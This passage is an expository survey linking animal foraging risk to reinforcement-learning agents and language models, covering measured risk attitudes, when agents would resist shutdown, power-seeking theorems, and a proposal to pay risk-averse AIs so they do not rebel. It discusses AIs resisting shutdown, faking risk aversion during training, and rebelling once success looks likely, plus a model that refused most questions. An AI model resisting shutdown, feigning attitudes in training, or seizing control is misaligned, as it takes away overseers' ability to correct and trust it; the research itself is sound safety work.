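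| Who pays for failures during learning | The animal | Nobody in simulation; the owner or users if it learns in real use |
| Knowledge of the odds | Estimates from limited experience | Exact in calculated policies; estimates from up to billions of steps in trained ones |
| Horizon | The rest of its life, with deadlines such as dusk | Set by the discount factor and the length of the episode |

The same mathematics applies to an artificial agent whenever its transitions and payoffs match the bird's. If a designer gives an agent a reward of 1 for finishing an episode with at least 40 units, and nothing otherwise, the agent's expected return equals the bird's chance of survival, so the best policy is the same for both. The benefit of switching between sources also applies to artificial agents, as does the advice to play safe when reserves are low but no deadline is near.

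Attitudes to risk can change with the reward. Above its threshold, the bird in the simplest model gains nothing from extra food, so it turns down a variable source with a higher average if that source raises its risk of starving. Jarne Ornia and colleagues studied an agent that gains from every extra unit. With a large enough budget, this agent takes the action with the highest average, and they prove that the budget needed for this falls as the deadline approaches. Near its deadline, an agent with a large budget can therefore be risk-neutral where a well-fed bird would be cautious.

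The claim that real animals follow the best policy assumes that past generations faced the problem often enough, and that the wrong choice reduced their fitness enough, for natural selection to shape their behaviour. The same claim about an artificial agent assumes that the agent encountered the relevant situations in training and that the algorithm found a good policy. Either assumption can be wrong, and both animals and agents can keep a habit in a new environment where it no longer helps.

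The gradual budget rule has a counterpart in training, where the algorithm gets little evidence about which of two actions is better when their values are nearly equal. Suppose an agent has the earlier bird's two sources and learns only whether each run ended in survival. When it expects 45 units, the chances of survival are 84% and 63%, so it needs about 30 runs with each source to tell them apart reliably. When it expects 80 units, it needs about 1,000 runs with each. A trained agent's preferences far from a threshold could therefore be close to arbitrary.

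The largest difference is that an animal that starves while testing a food source can't use what it learned, whereas a simulated agent can starve thousands of times and keep learning. The animal has to either inherit a tendency to switch or generalise from milder shortages. So the animals' poor record and the juncos' success are equally weak evidence about whether trained agents would switch.

How an animal learns the odds also affects its choices. Houston and Rosenström describe an experiment in which rhesus monkeys gambled more when they had learned an option's odds through experience than when a visual cue showed the odds. An agent that has to discover the odds may likewise behave differently from one that can observe them, even if both have the same objective.

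### Deep reinforcement learning agents that forage

Researchers have trained neural networks on foraging tasks, and some of the results resemble animal behaviour. Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 12 agents in a simulated 3D world with two patches of food. Each patch gave less reward the longer an agent stayed, and entering one patch refilled the other. According to the marginal value theorem, a classic result in ecology, a forager gets the most food by leaving a patch when its yield falls to the average for the whole environment, counting travel time.

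The agents left after about 122 steps on average, when a patch was yielding about 30% of its initial reward. For each extra metre between the patches, they stayed about 10 steps longer. Staying longer when patches are farther apart is what the theorem predicts and what animals do. The agents also stayed about 16 steps longer than the theorem's optimum, as people and other animals often do in laboratory versions of the task. This was largely because the agents discounted later rewards, which makes food in the current patch more attractive than food after a journey. Once Wispinski and colleagues allowed for discounting, the agents' behaviour was close to optimal.

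The agents in that task could not starve. *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens, 2024) describes agents that could, in a world built on the computer game Doom. Each agent had a satiety level between 0 and 100 that fell steadily. The reward at every frame was the current satiety, and the episode ended when satiety reached zero. Some objects added between 10 and 50 points and others removed between 5 and 25, so the agent had to learn from their appearance which to eat.

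An agent that did nothing survived for 200 frames. In the hardest version, where photographs represented the foods, agents needed a network with memory to last more than a few hundred frames. The longest-lived agents in every version had memory and a direct reading of their satiety. The reading helped them avoid overeating and depleting the food supply, and their estimates of value closely followed their satiety. They had therefore learned to take their reserves into account, which any agent must do before it can follow the energy budget rule.

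This task didn't test the rule, because it never offered a choice between a steady food and a variable one with the same average. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a trained deep reinforcement learning agent makes the switch. In the closest work, Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculated the best policies for agents with a budget instead of training agents to find them.

A small change to the Doom task would test whether an agent has learned the best policy or merely to gamble when hungry. In the simplest version of the task, all the nourishing objects look like the same red apple but add 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 points. Suppose these amounts are equally likely, and a new green apple always adds 30. An agent with 2 points left that must spend 35 to reach its next meal will starve if it eats the green apple, but has a 40% chance of surviving if it eats the red one. If reaching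 the next meal takes only 25 points, the green apple guarantees survival and the red one gives a 60% chance. An agent that had learned the best policy would choose the red apple in the first case and the green one in the second, while one that had merely learned to gamble when hungry would choose the red apple in both.

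## Risk attitudes of language models

Researchers can test a language model's risk attitude by describing a gamble in a sentence and asking for a choice, whereas testing whether a simulated forager gambles when it should requires building a world and training an agent in it. The language model's own reward usually doesn't depend on its answer, so budgets, deadlines and survival bonuses don't determine what it should choose. Any risk attitude it shows comes from the text it learned from, its later training or the wording of the question.

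### Asking for a certainty equivalent

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured certainty equivalents for current and older models. In the basic test, the model chooses between a sure number of tokens, which are points in an imaginary game, and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount ranges from 5 to 15, and the model answers each version 50 times. The researchers fit a curve to the share of answers that take the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the curve reaches 50%.

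For OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6. The smaller models changed less smoothly. The smallest dropped from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 with GPT-5.4, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

A score of 9.5 counts as risk-neutral even though the gamble averages 10. The sure amounts are whole numbers, so a model that prefers the gamble to a sure 9 but takes a sure 10 scores about 9.5. A risk-neutral model can answer this way because it is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 10. A model that valued the gamble at 9.1 would give the same answers, so the test can miss mild risk aversion.

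Newer models also give steadier answers, with Claude Opus 5 as the main exception. When the researchers repeated the same question, the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent was 0.31 tokens for Opus 5 and at most 0.03 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Showing all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens and didn't move the others'. These results contradict the text of the paper, which describes Opus 5 as more stable than the other three models.

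### Larger stakes and realistic stories

A model that is neutral about 20 tokens may not be neutral about larger prizes. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles in dollars that paid either half or one and a half times their average, with equal probability. These are the approximate discounts from the average that the models applied:

| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
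| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

Sonnet 5 valued an even chance of $5 million or $15 million at about $7.6 million, a discount of 24% from the average prize. If a model valued each prize by its logarithm, the discount would be 13% at every scale, so a logarithmic curve can't explain why the discount grew with the size of the prizes. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, gave values within 4% of the average at every scale. A company that tests a model with small sums before trusting it with large ones could be misled about how the model will invest.

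Some models also changed their answers according to who would receive the tokens. With an average of 10 tokens at stake, the certainty equivalents included:

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models tested answered differently depending on the recipient, and all five were most cautious when the recipient was a human. The researchers then told the models that the tokens would determine something else, such as how much extra computing power the recipient got. Where this reliably changed the answers, it nearly always made them more cautious, but GPT-5.6 Sol's answers didn't reliably change.

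Models departed furthest from risk neutrality in thirteen realistic stories about subjects such as agriculture, medicine and an AI's own resources. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of them, while most other models stayed close to neutral. The main exception was a decision about a teachers' pension fund, where GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse.

In one story, an AI could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or accept an even chance of making 80 or 10. The gamble averages 45, but Opus 5 chose the sure 14. It wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight catches its errors. An agent that doesn't value more autonomy has no reason to gamble for it, so this choice may reflect the model's goals instead of its attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the two.

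Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. It refused every question about tokens for itself when nothing further depended on them, and 70% of the questions in the stories about AI. Opus 5 had refused none of its 17,750 questions. The paper describes Opus 5.5 as more extremely risk-averse, but a refusal doesn't provide a certainty equivalent, and the researchers left the model out of their main analysis. The wording seems to have triggered many of the refusals. In the story about autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

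### Calculating the average and acting on it

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier and closer to risk-neutral because they more often calculate each option's expected value and pick the higher one. The calculation gives the same answer however a researcher phrases the question. In support of this, older models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts at once or explained their reasoning before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

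But older models could already calculate expected values. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and had two other language models classify the written reasoning. This included 13,538 responses in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. Apart from GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 and Llama 3.3, every model stated an expected value in at least 93% of these responses, and the stated value was rarely wrong. The older models more often chose against it because of the story.

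Among responses that picked the option with the higher average, the share that never discussed the story rose from 35% with GPT-4o to 93% with GPT-5.6. So the main change seems to be that newer models act on the expected value, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably show how it reached its answer.

Some cautious answers changed little when the stories were reworded. In stories where a low outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, rewording moved the certainty equivalent by at most 6% of the range of sure amounts. In stories where a low outcome was just a smaller quantity, rewording moved it by 15% to 24%. A stated consequence acts like the threshold in the energy budget rule, so a model could be risk-averse in the stated quantity while remaining neutral about the consequence.

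Newer models tend to be closer to risk-neutral, but this is only a correlation. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 may differ in size, training data and every later stage of training, so comparing them can't show which difference changed their risk attitudes. Some model families also moved the other way. On purely numerical gambles, Llama 4 and GLM-5.2 are more cautious than their predecessors.

### Separating the stages of training

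Open models provide better evidence because researchers can compare versions that share the same starting point. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models on variations of three pairs of gambles. The leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a risk-neutral agent, compared with less than 0.5 for conversational models. The same split appeared between paired open models, such as the ordinary and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Training for mathematical reasoning therefore seems to push models towards choosing by expected value.

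This training often includes reinforcement learning, but that may not be the part that changes risk attitudes. Ge and colleagues tested saved copies of open models after each training stage. They found no systematic effect from reinforcement learning with software-checked answers or from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They suspect, but have not confirmed, that the change comes from the earlier stage, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Their test was also narrow, with only three pairs of gambles.

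Training models to be harmless, helpful and honest appears to have the opposite effect. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) started with Mistral 7B, a small open model that mostly described itself as risk-neutral. After they fine-tuned it on examples of all three qualities, 98% of its responses were risk-averse. The fine-tuned model also invested less in a simulated gamble, and instructing it to be risk-loving didn't easily reverse the change. Because the study compared the same model before and after fine-tuning, it is evidence that this fine-tuning caused the change. But the researchers trained the model on example answers, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

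*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) extended the research to 50 models and reports that a 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduces its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The two kinds of training could thus have opposite effects on a model's risk appetite, and the balance between them might explain why Opus 5 differs from competing models. Testing this would require copies of Opus 5 from before and after each kind of training, which aren't public.

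*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) found a smaller effect from ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. On a 13-question survey where higher scores mean more risk-taking, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 27.8 to 25.6 after instruction tuning, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 26.9 to 22.7. Llama's consistency changed more. The best-fitting utility curve predicted 70% of its choices between gambles before tuning and 94% after.

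Language models' risk attitudes depend on how the models answer as well as how developers train them. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments by answering with a single letter, without written reasoning. The models saw only each investment's expected return and standard deviation. All twelve were risk-averse, including Qwen3-8B, which was close to risk-neutral in the dollar gambles used by Mikaelson and colleagues.

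Risk aversion varied almost fourfold across models. According to the fitted formulas, Qwen3-8B would prefer an 8% expected return with a standard deviation of 30% to a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, while Ministral 3 8B would prefer the safer investment. Answering with a single letter may prevent the calculation that brings other answers closer to risk neutrality. The investment setting may also encourage caution, as it did in the story about the pension fund.

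### A target level of risk aversion

Developers can also train a risk attitude deliberately. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched each level. Other researchers want to know whether an attitude that a model learns from small gambles will persist when the stakes are enormous. They are interested because of an argument that people could pay a risk-averse AI to cooperate.

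The usual target is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). An agent with CARA values an amount of money x as

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

where α sets the degree of risk aversion. Its certainty equivalent for a gamble X is

CE = −(1/α) × ln E[e^(−αX)]

This is the exponential utility described earlier, with β = −α, applied to money instead of return. With α = 0.01 per dollar, the agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, because the average of e^(−0.01X) is (e^(−1) + 1)/2 = 0.684, and −100 × ln 0.684 is about 38. It would therefore give up the gamble for a sure $40 but not for a sure $35.

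"Constant" means that the agent's existing wealth doesn't affect its choices. An agent whose utility is the square root of its total wealth would value the same gamble at $25 if it had nothing and at $49.94 if it already had $10,000. An agent with CARA values it at $38 in both cases. A trainer can therefore tell which choice to reward without knowing what else the agent owns.

CARA also caps the value of gambles on large prizes. With α = 0.01, a 50% chance of winning is worth at most about $69 to the agent, however large the prize. The agent still accepts some gambles. It values a 75% chance of $600 at about $138, so it prefers that gamble to a sure $5.

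### From small gambles to enormous ones

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In the test, the safe option, "Cooperate", offers a higher chance of a moderate prize, and "Rebel" offers a lower chance of a far larger one. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) at α = 0.01 always cooperates, while a risk-neutral agent rebels.

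They compared several methods. One was fine-tuning on 1,000 worked answers. "Tie training" replaced 300 of those with questions in which two or three options were equally good. Activation steering leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts its internal activity as it runs. The ICML workshop's abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives slightly different results from the July 2026 paper:

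| Method | Safe choices, workshop abstract | Safe choices, July paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.45% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | about 65% | about 70% |
| Tie training | 67% | about 70% |
| DPO | 46% | 52% |
| Activation steering | poor on Qwen | 39% |

Training on small gambles therefore had a large effect on choices about enormous ones, and the researchers found similar effects in other small models. But even with the best methods, the model took the risky option about 30% of the time. Over ten independent choices of this kind, it would have about a 97% chance of taking the risky option at least once. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet a reliable failsafe.

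The risk aversion also spread partly to choices about hours of computing time, lives saved and money for a user. This may be unwelcome, because a model that applied the same formula to lives would save 40 people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving 100, although the gamble would save 50 on average.

### Training a character instead of examples

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach models risk aversion without showing them the test's format. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". One copy of a model, the teacher, had the description in its instructions. Another copy, the student, answered questions without it, and training moved its answers closer to those the teacher would give. The 960 practice situations covered subjects such as personal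 finance and charity, but did not include menus of two gambles with numerical probabilities.

The researchers trained four models with twelve versions of the description. The two Gemma models nearly matched their teachers, while the two Qwen models learned much less. Versions that described what kind of agent the model is did better than versions that gave it rules for particular situations, and adding worked examples generally didn't help. In the Gemma models, the risk aversion transferred strongly to computing time and more weakly to lives saved and a user's money. Character training didn't consistently beat Zhang and colleagues' methods on these transfer tests.

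Character training did much better for the Qwen models when the form of the question changed. Four tests placed the decision inside a longer task, required a tool call, replaced numerical probabilities with words, or asked for a free choice of how much to risk. The best students of the two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked answers or pairs. This comparison somewhat favors character training because it uses the best of twelve students. With Gemma, the other methods did as well or better.

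Gemma-4-31B's student was too cautious on every test gamble near the point where an agent with CARA would be indifferent. A model can therefore score well on tests that reward the safer option without having learned the intended formula.

The training also made all four models more likely to say they prefer a smaller immediate reward to a larger later one, a tendency called myopia. If this carried over to behaviour, it could make an agent less careful to avoid ending an episode, as a lower discount factor did for the walking robot.

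Answers about survival instinct changed in different directions across the four models, so risk aversion didn't reliably make them express less concern about continuing to operate. Answers about wealth-seeking stayed close to the original models' answers, which is a little surprising because the descriptions stated that extra resources quickly lose value. Either the training mainly changed choices between gambles, or the wealth questions measure something else.

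### Do answers about gambles predict behaviour?

Even a perfect measurement of a model's risk attitude wouldn't be enough to predict its behavior in a task because, as in the coin game, behavior also depends on the budget and the number of rounds left. A certainty equivalent for 20 tokens doesn't measure how a model will respond to either.

Several studies find that models' risk attitudes carry over between tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared models on three tasks, including steering a drone and allocating care to patients. In most cases, a model that took more risks than others in one task also did so in the other two. This helps in choosing the more cautious of two models, but not in predicting how much risk either will take in a new task.

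*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether copies of Llama 3.3 70B would act on an assigned attitude to risk in a foraging game. Each copy received one of eight descriptions of a risk attitude, then chose repeatedly among nine locations, where those with more food had a higher risk of predator attack. The copies were given the rewards but had to learn the risks from experience. Copies with more risk-seeking descriptions took more risks. This shows that a model can apply an attitude from its instructions over many choices, but the study didn't test whether a model's answers about gambles, without an assigned attitude, predict how it plays.

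*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers and used them to predict the models' choices in the final round of several games. The predictions differed from actual play, most consistently for the money that the model itself would receive. Differences in planning couldn't explain the mismatch because no later rounds remained.

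*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also reports that models' behaviour can fail to match their preferences, even when they state those preferences consistently. The seven models it tested answered consistently enough for a single ranking of outcomes to predict 94% of their other answers. The questions were about religions, animals, countries and policies, so the result is only indirect evidence about risk.

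A model's choices can also depend on how it learns the odds. Ge and colleagues described some gambles in words and showed others as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The leading reasoning models' choices changed only moderately between the two formats. Conversational models and most of the open reasoning models moved much further from expected value when they saw only the payoffs. An agent in a real task often has to work from such a record.

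*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models in an interactive game, which comes closer to the situation of an agent with a budget. The models had different styles of play, and usually took fewer risks when the general level of risk rose. They also differed in how they responded to their own capacity to absorb a loss, which a question about a single gamble doesn't measure.

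Mikaelson and colleagues warn that their results may not predict actions such as cheating on a task or evading oversight. All their gambles have even odds, whereas an AI deciding whether to break a rule might face a small chance of a very large gain or loss.

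## Predicting whether an agent will avoid shutdown

An AI that resists shutdown takes a gamble of this kind, because it may fail and end up worse off than if it had complied. Whether it has any reason to try depends partly on its training. The walking robot learned to avoid falls because a fall cut off its reward, but it takes several more steps to conclude that any agent trained with rewards will protect itself from its operators.

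### Four conditions

The reasoning that predicts caution about falls also predicts that an agent will avoid shutdown if:

- shutdown, or something the agent treats in the same way, cut off its reward during training
- continuing was worth more to the agent than ending
- the agent's actions could affect whether or when the ending came
- what the agent learned carries over to deployment, when people put it to use.

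An agent that meets these conditions shows instrumental self-preservation. It avoids shutdown because operating for longer serves some other goal.

The prediction fails if the training software doesn't treat a shutdown as a loss. Suppose a delivery robot can use a corridor where an operator stops it 10% of the time, or take a detour that reduces its reward by 2 points. The rest of its episode is worth 100 points. If the software records a stop as a termination, the robot loses 10 points on average by using the corridor, so it learns to take the detour. If the software records a truncation, the algorithm still credits the robot with the 100 points it could have gone on to earn. Being stopped then doesn't lower the robot's estimated return, so it has no reason to avoid the operator.

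An agent may also gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. A walking robot that loses 2 points per step would get a higher return by pressing its own stop button, and an agent that has finished its only rewarded task would get the same return either way.

An agent can't learn from training to prevent an ending that it can't influence. The hopping robot, for example, couldn't change its 300-step limit. An agent that plans with a model of its surroundings could be an exception, because it might work out that disabling a timer would help, even if it had never tried doing so.

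The hardest condition to check is whether what an agent learns in training carries over to shutdown. Learning to keep its balance teaches a robot nothing about operators or off buttons. Many agents also stop learning when training ends, so in deployment they act on the habits or goals they have already formed.

### Resistance as a gamble

An agent that would rather continue may still comply, because resisting can fail. Suppose complying leaves it with 3 units of some resource, successful resistance with 20, and failed resistance with nothing. A risk-neutral agent resists if its chance of success is above 3/20, or 15%. An agent that values resources by their square root needs a chance above √3/√20, or 39%. The minimum chance of success depends on what the agent keeps by complying:

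| Units kept by complying | Risk-neutral agent | Agent with square-root value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any chance | any chance |
| 3 | 15% | 39% |
| 10 | 50% | 71% |
| 16 | 80% | 89% |

Two agents can therefore want to continue equally strongly and still behave differently, because one is more averse to risk. But if complying is worth nothing to them, both resist at any chance of success, so making an agent more risk-averse reduces resistance only if complying has some value to it. Complying is like the steady food source for the forager far below its threshold, which gives it almost no chance of survival.

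A penalty for failed resistance can give an agent something to lose. If the risk-neutral agent ends up with −10 units when it fails, rather than zero, it needs a 33% chance of success to justify resisting, even when complying is worth nothing. But the penalty only works if the agent can actually incur it. An agent with nothing left to lose has limited liability, like the assistant with a small budget.

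### Paying an AI to cooperate

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose paying AIs for their work so that they have something to lose by rebelling. Their example is an AI that has ended up with the unintended goal of making paperclips. If it openly pursues this goal, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it would lose little by attempting a rebellion, even one that might fail. If the AI were paid and could spend the money as it liked, subject to some vetting, it would forfeit its future pay if it rebelled and failed.

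Payment alone would be far too expensive if the AI were risk-neutral in resources, because an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half of it to cooperate. So Thornley and MacAskill also want developers to train AIs to be risk-averse in resources, ideally with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). In their main example, an AI with α = 0.01 per dollar thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that, if it cooperates, people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars. A failed rebellion or a broken promise leaves it with nothing.

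They write the AI's utility as u(x) = 1 − e^(−0.01x), which is the earlier CARA formula plus 1. It is zero for no money and approaches 1 for an unlimited amount. The AI therefore cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5 × 1

This simplifies to e^(−0.01x) < 1/51, so x must exceed 100 × ln 51, or $393.18. An offer of $394 is enough, even though the agent would gain the whole universe if it rebelled successfully.

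In general, if P is the AI's estimated chance of payment and S its estimated chance of a successful rebellion, the offer must exceed (1/α) × ln(P/(P − S)). With α = 0.01, the formula gives these minimum offers, rounded up:

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Minimum offer |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10% | $22 |
| 90% | 50% | $82 |
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 99% | 98% | $460 |
| 50% | 51% | no offer is enough |

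Developers can spread the offer over time. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, $394 today is worth about as much as a wage of 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying much more, partly because developers might misjudge the AI's risk aversion or its trust in them.

More risk aversion isn't always safer. By the same formula, a very risk-averse AI, with α above about 0.07, would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. At the other extreme, an AI with α = 0.000001 is almost risk-neutral about $1,000 but would still cooperate for about $3.94 million.

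### Tying payments to reward

Developers could train this attitude with gambles for real money, but Thornley and MacAskill also describe a way to build it into ordinary reinforcement learning. The AI receives a payment at every step and can see how much it has earned. The trainer sets each payment so that the utility of the AI's total earnings rises by a fixed multiple β of that step's discounted reward. Added up over an episode, these increases give

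utility of final earnings = β × return + constant

A policy with a higher expected return always has a higher expected utility of money. Suppose α = 0.01, β = 0.4 and the AI starts with no money. A return of 1 then pays $51 in total, and a return of 2 pays $161. Ordinary training favors neither a sure return of 1 nor an even chance of 0 or 2. With the payments added, it therefore favors neither a sure $51 nor an even chance of $0 or $161, which averages about $80. This is the intended degree of risk aversion.

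This exact match also limits what the training can teach. During training, an AI that cared only about reward and ignored the money would behave the same way as one that valued money as intended. The two would behave differently later, when people offered money without reward.

### Objections to the payment scheme

No payment will deter an AI from rebelling once it thinks that a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but expect less powerful AIs to come first. Developers could pay those AIs to reveal their true goals and do safety research, which might help align their successors. But an AI could also cooperate while its chances were poor and rebel when they improved, in which case the payments would only have delayed the rebellion.

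An outsider might try to outbid the developers. Risk aversion helps here because the AI's choice depends more on the chance of being paid than on the amount. It prefers a 51% chance of $394 from its developers to a 50% chance of the universe from someone else. But this assumes the developers are more trustworthy than the outsider, so they would need a record of keeping their promises.

A risk-averse AI might also take over to prevent a disaster. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI could use its pay to soften a disaster, and that it values this almost as much as preventing one. They add to the main example a 20% chance of a disaster that only a successful rebellion would prevent, and the AI prefers to cooperate. Rebelling leaves a 10% chance of the full disaster, while cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance of the full disaster and a 10.2% chance of one softened by the payment.

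The reply works less well for instructions that greatly increase a very small risk. The AI would follow an instruction that made a disaster 1,000 times more likely only if it were more than 99.9% sure it could still receive and spend its pay during the disaster. They therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal such as maximising human welfare.

The largest uncertainty is whether training would produce the right attitude to risk. An AI with ambitious goals could fake risk aversion during training. Thornley and MacAskill think this is less likely than faking obedience, because risk aversion is simple, easy to reward accurately and compatible with many goals, so an AI might learn it before it can deceive in this way. They call such claims speculative. In the tests on small models described earlier, risk aversion learned from small gambles carried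 over only partly to enormous ones.

### Do most goals favor avoiding shutdown?

The payment scheme is a precaution against AIs whose goals give them a reason to resist. Several theorems address how common such goals are. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many environments where people can shut down or destroy an agent, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

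A small example shows what "most" means. Suppose an agent can shut down or enter one of three rooms, and it stays forever wherever it goes. The four outcomes give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per step, in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 orders, so the agent avoids it in the other 18, or 75%. The general theorem extends this comparison to sets of possible futures. Roughly, if one action leaves open all the kinds of future that another does, plus others, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favor the first action as the second.

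*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, raised the guaranteed share of rearrangements that favor avoiding shutdown from half to three quarters in one small environment. It also showed that this share can grow with the number of ways to continue.

These theorems cover only optimal policies and most, not all, reward functions, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) emphasises both limits. It adds that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. It also says that nobody yet knows whether today's leading AI systems represent shutdown as a cost.

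### From optimal policies to trained agents

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended the argument to agents that have learned a goal. They represent the goal as a reward function that explains everything the agent did in training. Many goals can explain the same behavior. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could have learned to reach either the coin or the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

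The agent then meets a new situation, where it can shut down or continue through states it has never seen. Training didn't constrain the rewards of those states, so swapping two of those rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. Suppose shutting down is best under the original goal. The agent would collect the shutdown state's reward only once, but it could keep returning to another state and collect that reward each time, so the shutdown reward must be higher. Swapping the two rewards lets the agent collect the higher one repeatedly, so continuing becomes the better choice.

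If there are n states that the agent can keep returning to, each goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that favor continuing. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, or 90% if there are nine such states.

The discount factor γ affects which states give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because the discounted number of visits to such a state must be greater than 1. If the agent takes ten steps to reach a state and can then stay there, this number is 3.9 with γ = 0.9 but 0.67 with γ = 0.8. An agent with a lower γ, which is more short-sighted, therefore has fewer such states.

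Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative. In imitation learning, a reward formula with this property gave agents a hidden bonus for surviving, and the assumption favors staying on here too. If most of the unseen states had negative rewards, many goals would favor shutting down at once. They also assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, and that it can't return from the new situation to a familiar state. The agent doesn't need to have experienced a shutdown in training, so the prediction depends almost entirely on what carries over to new situations.

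### Two critiques from June 2026

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all goals that fit the training are equally likely. If they were, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have at most an even chance of leaving an unattended albino snake alone, and the chance would be lower the more other options it had for what to do to the snake. But modern AI systems learn general features such as theft and apply them to new cases. An agent that had learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations would probably honour them in unfamiliar ones.

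This objection is strong for language models, which learn from an enormous variety of text, but weaker for narrowly trained agents such as the one in CoinRun, which did learn the wrong goal. It also holds only if training has taught the agent something about how to respond to shutdown requests.

Thorstad also examines a theorem that Thornley published in 2024. One of its assumptions is that the agent cares only about what happens after it has or hasn't interfered with its shutdown button, not about the interference itself. Such an agent prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and presses the button itself if it prefers shutdown.

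A request to shut down can change those expectations. Suppose an agent thinks that continuing will gain 10 points, with a 1% chance of a disaster that costs 100 points instead. Continuing is worth 8.9 points on average. If the request raises the agent's estimate of the chance of disaster to 20%, continuing is worth −12, so the agent does better by shutting down, which is worth 0. This works only if the agent's own goal counts the disaster as bad. The paperclip-making AI would learn from the same request only that people were about to stop it.

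One proposed remedy is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter episodes. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. If a short episode offers one coin and a long one offers ten, an ordinary agent chooses the long episode, while an agent that picks the length at random averages 5.5 coins. The loss grows with the amount of useful work the agent could have done in the extra time.

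The other critique, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), concerns counting reward functions. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the example with three rooms, if Dreamland has 97 states, it contains the highest reward in 97% of rearrangements, so most reward functions favor entering it.

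If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to stop them. If agents would treat Dreamland much like an ordinary shutdown, the number of states doesn't predict their behaviour, which also undermines the original theorem as a prediction. Thorstad makes the same point about people, arguing that someone who helps an old lady across the street isn't lucky to have avoided robbing her, no matter how many crimes were possible.

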